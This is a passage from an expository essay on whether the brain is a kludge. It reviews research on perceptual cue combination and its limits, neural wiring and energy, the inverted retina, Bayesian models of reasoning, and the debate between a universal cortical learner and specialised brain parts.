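which is better than sight alone. A plain average of the two would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch altogether. In this example, touch improves the estimate only if its weight is below 0.4, so a brain that combined the senses carelessly would do better to use one of them.

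In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people give sight and touch the right weights. Four people judged the height of virtual ridges (about 55 mm), which they saw in a mirror and felt through two devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. This setup let the experimenters make a ridge look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, and make sight less reliable by adding random noise to the picture.

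They first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could tell two ridges apart 84 per cent of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5 per cent. By sight, they needed a difference of 4 per cent with a clear picture and 20 per cent with the noisiest one. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so they determine the ideal weights for combining the two senses, which give sight about 82 per cent of the weight with the clear picture and about 15 per cent with the noisiest.

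People's judgments closely matched the predictions. As the picture got noisier, they relied less on sight and more on touch. Using both senses made them more precise than using either alone, by about the predicted amount. The noise changed at random between trials, so they had to find the right weights within a second. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, and none of them noticed that the ridges sometimes looked different from how they felt.

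Psychologists had long known that people mostly believe their eyes when sight and touch disagree. The experiment suggests that they do so because sight is usually more precise, rather than because the brain is biased in favour of it. The brain may not need to calculate any variances. Ernst and Banks pointed out that if different neurons respond best to different heights, a clear view will produce a sharp peak of activity and a poor one a broad peak. Multiplying the activity from the two senses would give a combined peak closer to the sharper one.

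### Where perception falls short

After results like this, many researchers began to describe perception in general as optimal. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) collected evidence against that view from eight classes of task. The table covers seven of them, with one of the proposed explanations for each.

| Task | Best policy | What people tend to do | Possible explanation |
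|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two equally common stimuli | Favour neither | Favour one | They give the same answer whenever unsure |
| Judge a series of unrelated stimuli | Ignore earlier ones | Repeat the last answer | The world usually changes slowly |
| Allow for one stimulus being more common | Shift towards it | Shift too little | They misjudge the probabilities |
| Earn the most in a fixed time | Balance speed and accuracy | Take too long | They can't time themselves exactly, and being too quick loses more |
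| Rate their own confidence | Match their accuracy | Overrate it on hard tasks and underrate it on easy ones | They distort the probabilities |
| Compare two stimuli instead of judging one | Become 1.41 times as sensitive | Often improve by less | They can't fully process both |
| Combine two cues | Weight each by 1/variance | Often give one too much weight | They don't know how reliable it is |

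The remaining class includes illusions and other distortions. For example, when two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. A Bayesian would expect the opposite, because small objects are usually lighter and expecting this should make the smaller one feel lighter.

Averaging across people can hide errors of this kind, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out and make a group look unbiased even when most of its members are biased. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people each spent four sessions judging whether a pattern of stripes tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer by more than chance would explain.

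Some of these errors matter outside the laboratory. Airport screeners and doctors looking for tumours miss too many rare targets, even with unlimited time. But after practising with feedback on a series in which targets are common, they search for longer and find more. So they can do better, but seem to have learned to stop searching too soon.

Confidence is another weak point. In one study, people's confidence reflected only about 77 per cent of the information evident in their answers. Some later studies found figures close to 100 per cent, but many found figures well below it.

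People also sometimes fail to combine cues optimally, even though cue combination did most to suggest that perception is optimal. In one experiment on locating objects by sight and sound, participants treated sight as more reliable than it was. In several others, they did no better with two cues than with one. Children don't combine cues optimally until about age ten. Rahnev and Denison observe that in the successful experiments, trained participants completed many trials with cues that nearly agreed. In some of the failures, one cue was unfamiliar, such as the slope of a surface felt with a single finger. Rahnev and Denison also suspect that researchers underreport failures because most set out to find optimal behaviour.

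People can make errors because they follow the wrong rule or because they apply the right one imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that most experiments can't distinguish the two. It tested both possibilities in a visual search task, and the model that fitted best followed Bayes' rule but made random errors in the calculation. A 2025 paper, *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, similarly found that both autistic and non-autistic adults took the uncertainty of what they saw into account, but not by the right amount. Both groups were further from the ideal when the image was faint.

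Most of this research offers people only two possible answers, but everyday decisions usually involve many. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments with more than two answers and found that most of the sensory information was lost before people made their decision. This loss was much larger than the one in the study of confidence.

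Summerfield and Li (2018) suggest that perceptual distortions help the brain code information efficiently. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it can't respond precisely to every level of brightness or tilt. If it adjusts its range to whatever it has encountered recently, it detects small differences better but distorts larger ones. For example, after someone stares at a slightly tilted line, a vertical line appears to tilt the other way. Researchers could test for this trade-off by checking whether people who show a stronger distortion also detect finer differences.

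Rahnev and Denison think it is meaningless to call perception optimal or suboptimal in general, because the answer depends on assumptions about the person's prior beliefs, the noise in the senses and how much each mistake matters. So they don't conclude that perception is badly designed. Mathematicians have shown that almost any decision rule is the best one under some prior. A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the results can therefore make nearly any behaviour look optimal. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring the reliability of each sense separately before they tested how people combine them.

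### The shortest wiring

Nerve fibres take up space and energy, so, all else being equal, the best arrangement of neurons keeps the fibres short. Suppose three clusters of neurons, A, B and C, lie in a row, one unit apart, with five fibres connecting A to B and one connecting B to C. The total fibre length is 5 + 1 = 6 units in the order A, B, C, and 10 + 1 = 11 units in the order A, C, B.

Cherniak studied this problem in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose nervous system biologists have mapped neuron by neuron. There are 11 × 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 40 million, ways to arrange its 11 main clusters of neurons, called ganglia, along the body. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and Rodriguez-Esteban (2020) report that the worm's actual arrangement has the shortest wiring of them all.

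But Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached a very different conclusion for 277 of the worm's individual neurons. Looking for the arrangement with the least wire, their program repeatedly exchanged the positions of three neurons without changing their connections, and found one that needed 48 per cent less. For 95 areas of the macaque cortex, it reduced the wire by 32 per cent. Exchanging a small area with a large one would push others out of place, so the researchers also tried exchanging only areas of nearly equal size, which still saved 12.5 per cent.

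Both results can be correct, because Cherniak moved whole ganglia, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag could move a neuron from one part of the body to another. Kaiser and Hilgetag also confirmed an earlier finding that 11 areas at the front of the macaque cortex are in the best arrangement when considered by themselves. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the ideal positions of 279 worm neurons and found that most of the neurons were close to those positions, although some were far away. Evolution seems to have kept wiring fairly short, but not as short as possible. Kaiser and Hilgetag sampled random rearrangements of the macaque areas, and every one increased the wiring by at least 14 per cent.

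They think the extra wire reduces the number of steps a signal must take. When they rewired each network using only the shortest possible connections, they saved up to 90 per cent of the wire, but signals had to pass through more neurons. Each extra step takes time and may lose the signal, since a synapse, the junction between two neurons, fails to pass on a signal 50 to 90 per cent of the time. The real networks needed nearly the fewest steps possible for networks of their size.

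This is a good reason for a brain to have some long connections, but it doesn't explain why the parts are where they are. The program saved a third of the macaque's wire by moving areas while keeping the same connections between them, so the number of steps didn't change. A small number of steps also doesn't require careful design. A network with as many connections as the macaque's, but placed at random, scored about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (the fewest possible steps) to 1 (the most).

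*Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (2023) examined scans of 280 young adults and found that arranging the brain's components differently would have shortened the wiring in every person. The paper argues from simulated brain activity that the actual arrangement supports patterns useful for thinking. That benefit might explain where the components sit as well as how they are connected, but so far the evidence comes from a simulation rather than from any difference in how well people think.

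The longer wiring isn't necessarily a kludge, because the program could rearrange the cortex in ways that evolution can't. In the macaque, swapping just two areas shortened the total wiring in 29 per cent of cases, so the arrangement isn't even a local optimum if only wiring length counts. But a mutation can't swap two areas of cortex and reconnect thousands of fibres correctly. Growing fibres have to find their way through an embryo, and some areas may have to stay near the eyes, ears or spinal cord. Nobody has yet worked out how much wiring could be saved by changes that an embryo could make.

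### The energy that neurons use

Long connections use a lot of energy. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated how the human cortex uses its energy. The whole brain takes in about 20 watts as glucose, but they attributed only about 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex, meaning combining the signals that arrive at each neuron. They attributed about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, to sending signals from one neuron to another.

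As a very rough estimate, people would save about 1.1 watts if they could save the same proportion of wire as the macaque and the energy for communication fell in proportion. That is about 1 per cent of the roughly 100 watts a resting adult uses. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the energy is used to release chemicals at synapses, however long the fibre is. But natural selection could probably act on even a fraction of 1 per cent of a body's energy, so genetic drift is an unlikely explanation for the extra wire.

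Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the least energy that physics allows for the same work. But that limit assumes an ideal device that nobody knows how to build, so it is as unfair a standard as Cherniak's perfectly consistent mind. Neurons compare better with real machines. Scheffer, in conference slides on the fly brain, notes that neurons signal with voltage changes of about 80 millivolts, while ordinary computer chips need at least 800. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone cuts power by a factor of about 100.

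To learn from these figures whether a brain could do the same work with less energy, researchers would also have to calculate the best design that living cells could produce. Levy and Calvert took a step toward this by estimating how many synaptic signals a neuron should receive before it fires if it is to use energy well. Their two calculations gave about 2,500 and 2,000, which agree quite closely given how many rough estimates went into them.

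### The backward retina

The human retina is probably the most famous example of bad design in the body. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back and point away from the light, which has to pass through several layers of neurons to reach them. The fibres that carry signals to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole that has no light-sensitive cells, so each eye has a blind spot. In an octopus's eye the light-sensitive cells face the light, the fibres leave from behind, and there is no blind spot. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that any engineer would laugh at the suggestion of wiring an eye the human way.

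The arrangement reflects how the eye develops and evolved. In vertebrates the retina forms from a pouch of the embryonic brain that folds in on itself, leaving the light-sensitive cells facing away from the incoming light. But biologists have since found that this does much less harm than it seems to. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues showed that long cells called Müller cells, which cross the retina from front to back, carry light through it like optical fibres. Amichai Labin and colleagues reported in 2014 that these cells direct red and green light to the cones, which we use for colour vision in daylight, and let more of the blue light reach the rods, which we use in the dark. At the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest, the layers of neurons lie to the side, giving light a clearer path.

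The Müller cells could support either side. They make the eye work well by guiding light past neurons that, in an octopus's eye, wouldn't be in the way. But this compensates for a fault without removing it, as a kludge does on Ely's definition.

Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson offered a stronger defence in *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?* (2022). An eye needs some distance between the lens and the light-sensitive cells to form a sharp image. A backward retina puts its neurons in that space, where an octopus has only clear jelly, so the eye needs less room behind the light-sensitive cells. This saves a lot of space in a tiny eye. If the light-sensitive cells have to be 0.1 mm behind the lens, and the neurons form a layer 0.05 mm thick, putting the neurons at the back would make that part of the eye 50 per cent deeper. Young fish have eyes not much bigger than this, so they benefit from a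 backward retina. An adult human eye is about 24 mm long and its retina is only a fraction of a millimetre thick, so the arrangement shortens our eyes by only about 1 per cent.

Early vertebrates were small, so the design may have been good when it appeared. Their larger descendants inherited it after most of the benefit had gone. Baden and Nilsson think later evolution has removed nearly all of its drawbacks.

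The blind spot is still a real defect, since it has no known benefit of its own. It lies about 15 degrees to the outer side of where the eye is looking and is about 5 degrees wide, enough to hide ten full moons in a row. We rarely notice it because the other eye covers the gap and the brain fills it in with whatever surrounds it. Someone with only one working eye can miss a car in it. But the defect is small, and the eye otherwise works very well despite its strange layout.

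### Everyday predictions

If people combine sight and touch almost perfectly, perhaps they also reason better than the experiments on heuristics and biases suggest. Many psychologists came to think so in the 2000s. The most influential evidence was a study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, whose questions included how long a cake would bake and how long a poem is if a friend says her favourite line is line 5.

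A Bayesian would start with the lengths of real poems. Suppose that half of them have 10 lines and half have 40, and that any line is equally likely to be someone's favourite. The chance that the favourite is line 5 is 1 in 10 for a short poem and 1 in 40 for a long one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the poem is short is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.025) = 0.8,

so the best guess is 10 lines. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did the same calculation with the lengths of poems in an online collection, and took the median of the resulting probabilities as the ideal answer. They found that people's typical answers were very close to the ideal for seven of their nine questions.

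Marcus and Davis criticised this and similar studies in 2013, arguing that researchers had chosen tasks on which people do well and had often chosen the details of their models after seeing the results. The model for the poetry question assumes that favourite lines are spread evenly through a poem. Marcus and Davis checked this against a collection of readers' favourite passages in *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* and found that the passages tend to come at the very beginning or end. Someone who names line 32 is therefore probably quoting the end of the poem. The table shows how many more lines people expected after the one named, and how many each model predicts.

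| Line named | People's answers | Original model | Recalculated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The original model matches people's answers fairly well, but much less closely than it first appeared to. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had plotted the total length of the poem, which made the match look better because anyone given line 67 can tell that the poem has at least 67 lines. The recalculated model uses more realistic information and fits much worse. If it is right, people's answers were far from ideal for the longer poems.

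The recalculation has weaknesses too. It relies on a fairly small collection in which most favourite passages are several lines long, and Marcus and Davis had to decide how to turn each passage into a single line. People may also have assumed that the experimenter picked the line number arbitrarily, so their reasoning may have been sound and only their belief about favourite lines wrong. But this supports the critique's main point that nobody can tell whether the answers were optimal without finding out separately what people believed.

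Marcus and Davis's complaint about the choice of tasks is harder to answer. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum had found that people could judge whether a tower of blocks would fall about as well as if they knew Newton's laws but saw the blocks slightly inaccurately. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance with three weights at a distance of 3 on the left and four weights at a distance of 2 on the right. The left side goes down, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. The model always gets this right unless its errors in judging position are nearly as large as the distances. But children and many adults count only the weights and say that the right side will go down. People may be good with towers because they have a lot of experience of piling things up, rather than because their minds contain general knowledge of physics.

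A third example is the rule by which people turn beliefs into choices. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed people a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". A speaker who wanted the circle should have said "circle", so if speaker and listener both reason perfectly, "blue" must mean the blue square. Frank and Goodman's model instead predicts a 43 to 57 split between the square and the circle, and people's bets were close to that. To get this result, the model assumes that speakers use the less helpful word a third of the time and that listeners split their bets. It describes people well partly because it assumes that they don't make the best choice.

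Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, defended Bayesian models against earlier critics who had said that they can be adjusted to fit anything. First, some have nothing to adjust. In experiments from the 1960s, for example, people drew coloured poker chips from bags with known contents, so the experimenter could calculate the correct belief exactly. Second, a model can be flexible without being vague. Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories has a number that researchers can vary, but once they fix it the predictions are definite, and rival models have done better. So Bayesian models can fail, and the faults that Marcus and Davis found lie in particular studies rather than in the method.

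The other reply, like the one Lieder and Griffiths gave to Davis and Marcus, is that the research was never meant to show that people are optimal. Rahnev and Denison note that Goodman and colleagues said this in their 2015 response to Marcus and Davis. Goodman's group uses Bayesian models to find out what people believe and how they draw conclusions from those beliefs. That is a good aim, but it means most of the studies don't bear on whether the brain is a kludge.

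The contrast between perception and reasoning may also be less sharp than it seems. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) reports experiments in which people judged the average tilt of several striped patches. When the patches were faint, people allowed for their uncertainty and relied more on the base rate, that is, on which answer was usually correct. When the patches were clear but tilted in very different directions, the average was also hard to judge, but people were overconfident and neglected the base rate, much as people do in the taxi problem. They seemed to allow for errors in seeing the patches but not for errors in combining what they saw.

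## Whether the brain is one learning method or many special parts

People combine sight and touch almost perfectly, yet many adults misjudge a simple balance. This unevenness would make sense if different parts of the brain worked in different ways, as Minsky believed. His belief is about how the brain is built, not how well it works. Many neuroscientists and AI researchers believe almost the opposite, that most of our abilities come from a single learning method.

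### Minsky's argument from diversity

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". In *Logical vs. Analogical* (1990), he explained why with the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book". Someone who hears it may picture the scene, imagine the feel of handing over a book, recall what usually happens when people give things, and wonder why Mary did it. The picture helps answer where the book is now, but not whether Jack should thank her. Minsky thought a mind needs several such representations, and managers that switch to another when one fails.

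Suppose each of three methods solves 60 per cent of problems. If they fail independently, about 94 per cent of problems (1 − 0.4³) can be solved by at least one of them. If all three fail on the same problems, the figure stays at 60 per cent, so the methods have to fail on different problems. The manager also has to recognise a failure, because picking a method at random would still solve only 60 per cent.

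*The Emotion Machine* (2006) extended the argument to feelings. Minsky described emotions such as anger as ways of thinking, each of which turns some of the mind's resources on and others off.

In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky also cited gene duplication as a biological reason to believe his theory. His example was the backbone, whose 30 or so vertebrae fall into four or five groups that arose by duplication and then diverged. But vertebrae are also variations on one design, so duplication could equally produce a brain that repeats one circuit with small changes.

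AI researchers had a similar dispute about machines. In the 1970s Roger Schank called those who relied on one formal method, such as logic, "neats", and those who combined whatever methods worked "scruffies". Minsky's theory was scruffy. In his 1990 essay he criticised both the logicians and the builders of neural networks for imitating physics, and recommended biology as a better model. He thought networks with little built-in structure could not do tasks such as parsing sentences.

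### One circuit throughout the cortex

The case for a single method begins with the cortex, the folded sheet of tissue that covers most of the brain. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On his view, a patch of cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and would have handled sound if it had received signals from the ears.

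Anatomists have found a good deal of support for this. Harris and Shepherd (2015) report in *The neocortical circuit* that cortical neurons belong to a few major classes, and that each class has remarkably similar properties and connections across areas. They think this points to a common strategy for handling sensation, movement and thought.

Similar anatomy doesn't prove that two brain areas could perform each other's functions. To test that, researchers have to change an area's input and see what the area does.

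### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT took one-day-old ferrets and cut off the sound signals to the relay station that serves the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the relay station instead, and it passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at one particular angle, and neurons with the same preference sit together in clusters. The clusters for all the different angles meet at points called pinwheels. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired auditory cortex also had clusters and pinwheels, and that its neurons were as selective about angle as those in normal visual cortex. But it had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its clusters were larger and less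 evenly spaced. Visual input had therefore created much, but not all, of the usual structure of visual cortex.

A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. The researchers had rewired only one side of each brain. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, using lights the normal side could detect. When they showed lights only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired pathway, but not when the stripes were as fine as those the normal pathway can detect.

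The poorer eyesight may not be due to the auditory cortex itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that most of its new fibres came from a different type of retinal cell from those that supply normal visual cortex. It's harder to say how far the result extends, because hearing and sight are both senses and the areas that handle them have similar layers. The experiment couldn't show that auditory cortex would learn to plan a journey, or that tissue outside the cortex would learn to see.

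### Visual cortex in people born blind

Blindness provides a natural version of the experiment. More than a third of the primate cortex takes part in vision, so a person who is blind from birth has a great deal of cortex without its usual input. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this cortex does instead. Some areas appear to keep their task but take their input from other senses. For example, an area that normally responds to moving images responds to moving sounds and to movement across the skin. This fits the idea of special parts, each doing one job with whatever information arrives.

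But the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to language and arithmetic, which have little in common with seeing. The response is stronger for meaningful words than meaningless ones and increases with the complexity of a sentence. People with a stronger response also do better on grammar tests. Such responses are usually stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults, so early experience seems to matter.

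Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that researchers had mistaken existing abilities for new ones. Visual cortex receives some signals about sound and touch in sighted people too, and blindness may only make them easier to detect. To prove that an area has reorganised, they want evidence that it has a new input, that it performs a computation it didn't perform before, and that the rest of the brain uses the result. In their view, no study of blindness had established all three.

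Xiao and colleagues accept this as a reasonable test for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger versions of old signals can explain responses that depend on grammar or on the difficulty of a sum. Some evidence also suggests that the brain uses these responses. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that blind people made more mistakes reading Braille when magnetic pulses disrupted their visual cortex. The pulses did not affect sighted people doing a similar touch task.

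However, even in people born without eyes, patterns of activity across the early visual cortex still follow the map of the visual field that sighted people have. People who gain sight late still don't see normally. According to *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, children born with dense cataracts end up with less sharp vision for every week that surgeons delay the operation. The cortex evidently needs early visual experience to develop normally, but their poorer vision could come from disuse rather than from language or touch taking over the visual cortex.

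The findings from ferrets and blind people are therefore strong evidence against the idea that each part of the cortex has one job fixed in advance, but much weaker evidence that any part could learn anything.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) draws the bolder conclusion that people are born with a reward system, a rough layout, a few simple circuits and the machinery for learning, and learn nearly everything else. Cannell contrasts this with a view he attributes to evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many inborn programs for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing mates, which makes the brain "a complex messy cludge of evolved mechanisms". Besides the ferrets, he cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in visual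 cortex.

He also argues that genes can't carry enough information to specify a mind. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 6 billion bits. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where each of the brain's 100 trillion connections leads would take more than half a million times as many bits as the genome holds. The genome therefore can't list every connection, but it could still encode a set of special parts. Even 1 per cent of it is about 60 million bits, enough for a great many rules on how to build different circuits.

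Cannell's other evidence was the success of artificial neural networks. In 2015 networks trained by one general method were already recognising images and speech and playing video games. The method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the network's error:

new strength = old strength − *r* × slope,

where the slope is how fast the error rises as the connection gets stronger, and *r* sets the size of the adjustment. If the slope is 2 and *r* is 0.1, the method lowers the strength by 0.2. Nothing in the rule depends on whether the task is vision or chess.

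*A Decade Later* (2025), a post by the company Cannell runs, says that progress in AI since then has proved him right. Minsky was certainly wrong about what such networks could do, since large ones now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. This shows that one general method is enough to produce these abilities, but not that the brain uses it.

Gradient descent requires each connection to receive information about its effect on errors that may appear many steps later. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons have no obvious way to send this information. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* replies that researchers have long had proposals for how neurons could send it, and suggests that no other method may search so many possible settings as efficiently. So the brain might use something similar to gradient descent, but nobody has shown that it does.

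Children also learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while developers train the models on trillions. An early commenter on Cannell's essay took this kind of difference as a sign that people start with stronger assumptions about the world. That is plausible, but children also learn from what they see and do, and the brain may have a better general method.

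The same reader objected that specialised areas lie in much the same places in everyone, and that damage to one of them can destroy a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell answered that damage to a computer also destroys whatever software is on it. Reading supports his answer, because literate people develop a reading area in nearly the same place, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for such an area to have evolved. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* notes that learning new skills often creates new specialised areas. An area's consistent location may therefore reflect only the connections it has at birth.

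### How much cortical areas differ

People who doubt that the cortex is uniform point to its anatomy. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that neuroscientists based their standard circuit on the primary visual cortex, an extreme case with unusually dense neurons and unusually distinct layers. Most other areas have less distinct layers, and some lack a clear fourth layer, which receives much of the input in sensory areas.

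Even sensory areas differ. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly all the excitatory neurons in the fourth layer of mouse visual cortex had the pyramid shape common elsewhere in the cortex. In the area for touch, most were star-shaped, and the layer also had a different type of inhibitory neuron.

Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, and two colleagues complain in *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still can't agree on whether the cortex has a standard circuit. They suggest that it may instead contain a varied set of building blocks, each performing a simple operation that many tasks can use. For example, sensory areas might have many circuits for recognising patterns, and frontal areas might have more circuits for holding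 information in mind.

Different anatomy doesn't always mean a different operation, however. Wang (2020), in *Macroscopic gradients of synaptic excitation and inhibition in the neocortex*, reports that the strength of the connections changes gradually across the cortex rather than at random. A simplified calculation shows how much a gradual change can do. Suppose the activity of a group of neurons fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, but the group feeds a fraction *w* of its activity back to itself. The activity then fades with a time constant of

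20 / (1 − *w*) milliseconds.

If *w* is 0.5, the time constant is 40 milliseconds, which suits an area that has to follow a changing scene. Raising *w* to 0.98 makes it one second, long enough to help hold a telephone number in mind while dialling. The two areas would seem to do different jobs, but their circuits would differ only in the value of *w*.

Defenders of uniformity accept that such explanations have limits. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* covers only sensory cortex, because there is good evidence that frontal areas compute differently. It attributes differences in layer thickness to differences in workload, but has no explanation for some differences in how neurons' activity varies together. Whether the cortex has one method or several may depend partly on how much areas can differ and still count as using variations of the same method.

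### Parts that learn in different ways

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and the cortex has about 16 billion. Even Cannell's universal learner has several specialised parts. He divides the brain into six main subsystems, including the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, and compares the basal ganglia to a computer's central processor.

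These parts seem to learn by different methods. In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed that the cortex, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia each specialise in a different type of learning. The table also includes the hippocampus, which can store an event after a single experience.

| Part | What guides its learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Regularities in the input | Telling apart the sounds of one's own language |
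| Cerebellum | Errors in a movement | Hitting a target while wearing glasses that shift the view |
| Basal ganglia | Rewards better or worse than expected | Finding out which of two buttons pays more |
| Hippocampus | One particular event | Remembering where one parked this morning |

Error signals and reward signals carry different information. A thrower who lands two inches to the left knows which way to correct. Someone who expected $5 and got $3 knows only that the result was $2 worse, and has to try something else to find out what to change. The circuits that use these signals differ to match. Each main output cell in the cerebellar cortex receives weak signals from over 100,000 fibres and a powerful one from a single fibre, which many researchers think signals errors. In the basal ganglia, the chemical dopamine appears to signal the difference between actual and expected reward.

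One part of the brain can't always take over the job of another. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus on both sides. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, and the rest of his brain never took over this job in the 55 years he had left. But he could learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised.

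Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed in 1996 that two of these parts can learn different things from the same experience. They trained rats in a plus-shaped maze, starting them in the south arm with food in the west arm. A rat could learn either where the food was or just to turn left. To find out which the rats had learned, they started them in the north arm, where a left turn leads east. After eight days of training most rats went west, to the right place, but after 16 days most turned left out of habit. When the experimenters then numbed part of the basal ganglia, the rats went west again, so they still knew where the food was even after habit had come to control their turns.

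Recent atlases of brain cells also show great variety outside the cortex. *Neural cell diversity in the light of single-cell transcriptomics* describes a project that sampled about 100 sites in the brains of three donors and sorted the neurons into 21 broad groups by which genes were active. Within each group, gene activity differed between regions. The project also sorted the cells into over 3,000 smaller groups, so the number of types depends on how finely one divides them. A mouse atlas from 2023 distinguished more than 5,000 cell types, with the greatest variety in regions described as older, such as the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which help control hunger, fear and other basic drives.

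This pattern fits a compromise proposed by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with little knowledge and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies its goals and rewards. If he is right, Cannell's description suits the cortex fairly well, and Minsky's suits the parts that determine what the cortex learns. The variety of cells supports this only indirectly, because a cell's genes don't reveal what its circuit computes.

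### Well-matched parts and badly learned skills

A brain with many special parts is a kludge only if the parts fit together badly, though Cannell's contrast suggests that any such brain is a kludge and a universal learner isn't. Different parts can fit together well, like the three heaters in the house that loses its gas and power in winter storms. Packard and McGaugh's rats had one system that quickly learned where the food was and another that slowly formed a habit. Knowing the place helps when the starting point changes, and a habit saves thought when it doesn't. To show that the two systems are badly matched, someone would have to find that habit takes control too early or too late, and that a different rule for switching would get the rats more food across the mazes they normally face. Marcus's commuter, who turns towards the office instead of the dentist, is an example of habit causing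 a mistake, but we would also need to count the mornings on which habit gets the commuter to work without thought.

A single general method can also learn crude rules. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia using 100 X-rays from one hospital, where 90 of the patients have it, and 100 from another, where 10 do. If it can recognise each hospital's machine, it can ignore the lungs, guess from the machine and be right 90 per cent of the time. At a third hospital, where half the patients have pneumonia, that rule would be right only half the time. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained on real X-rays could tell almost perfectly which hospital they came from, and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't seen. Its learning method wasn't makeshift, and had found a rule that worked on the examples it was given.

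Cannell thinks many human biases have a similar origin. He argues that if people learn nearly all their ways of thinking, a bias mostly shows that they haven't had the time, energy or motivation to learn a better one. Education should then reduce bias a lot. Statistics courses helped students with the Linda problem only when they could compare the two statements about her, so the evidence there is mixed. Cannell could reply that a few courses are very little practice compared with a lifetime of judging people by resemblance.

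Learning can also get stuck much as evolution does. Someone who types 40 words a minute with two fingers might reach 70 with all ten, but would drop to 15 while learning, so they keep using two because they have a report due every week. A brain that learned everything by one elegant method could still end up with many habits like this. Conversely, a brain could have many untidy-looking inborn circuits that work together better than any other arrangement evolution could have reached.
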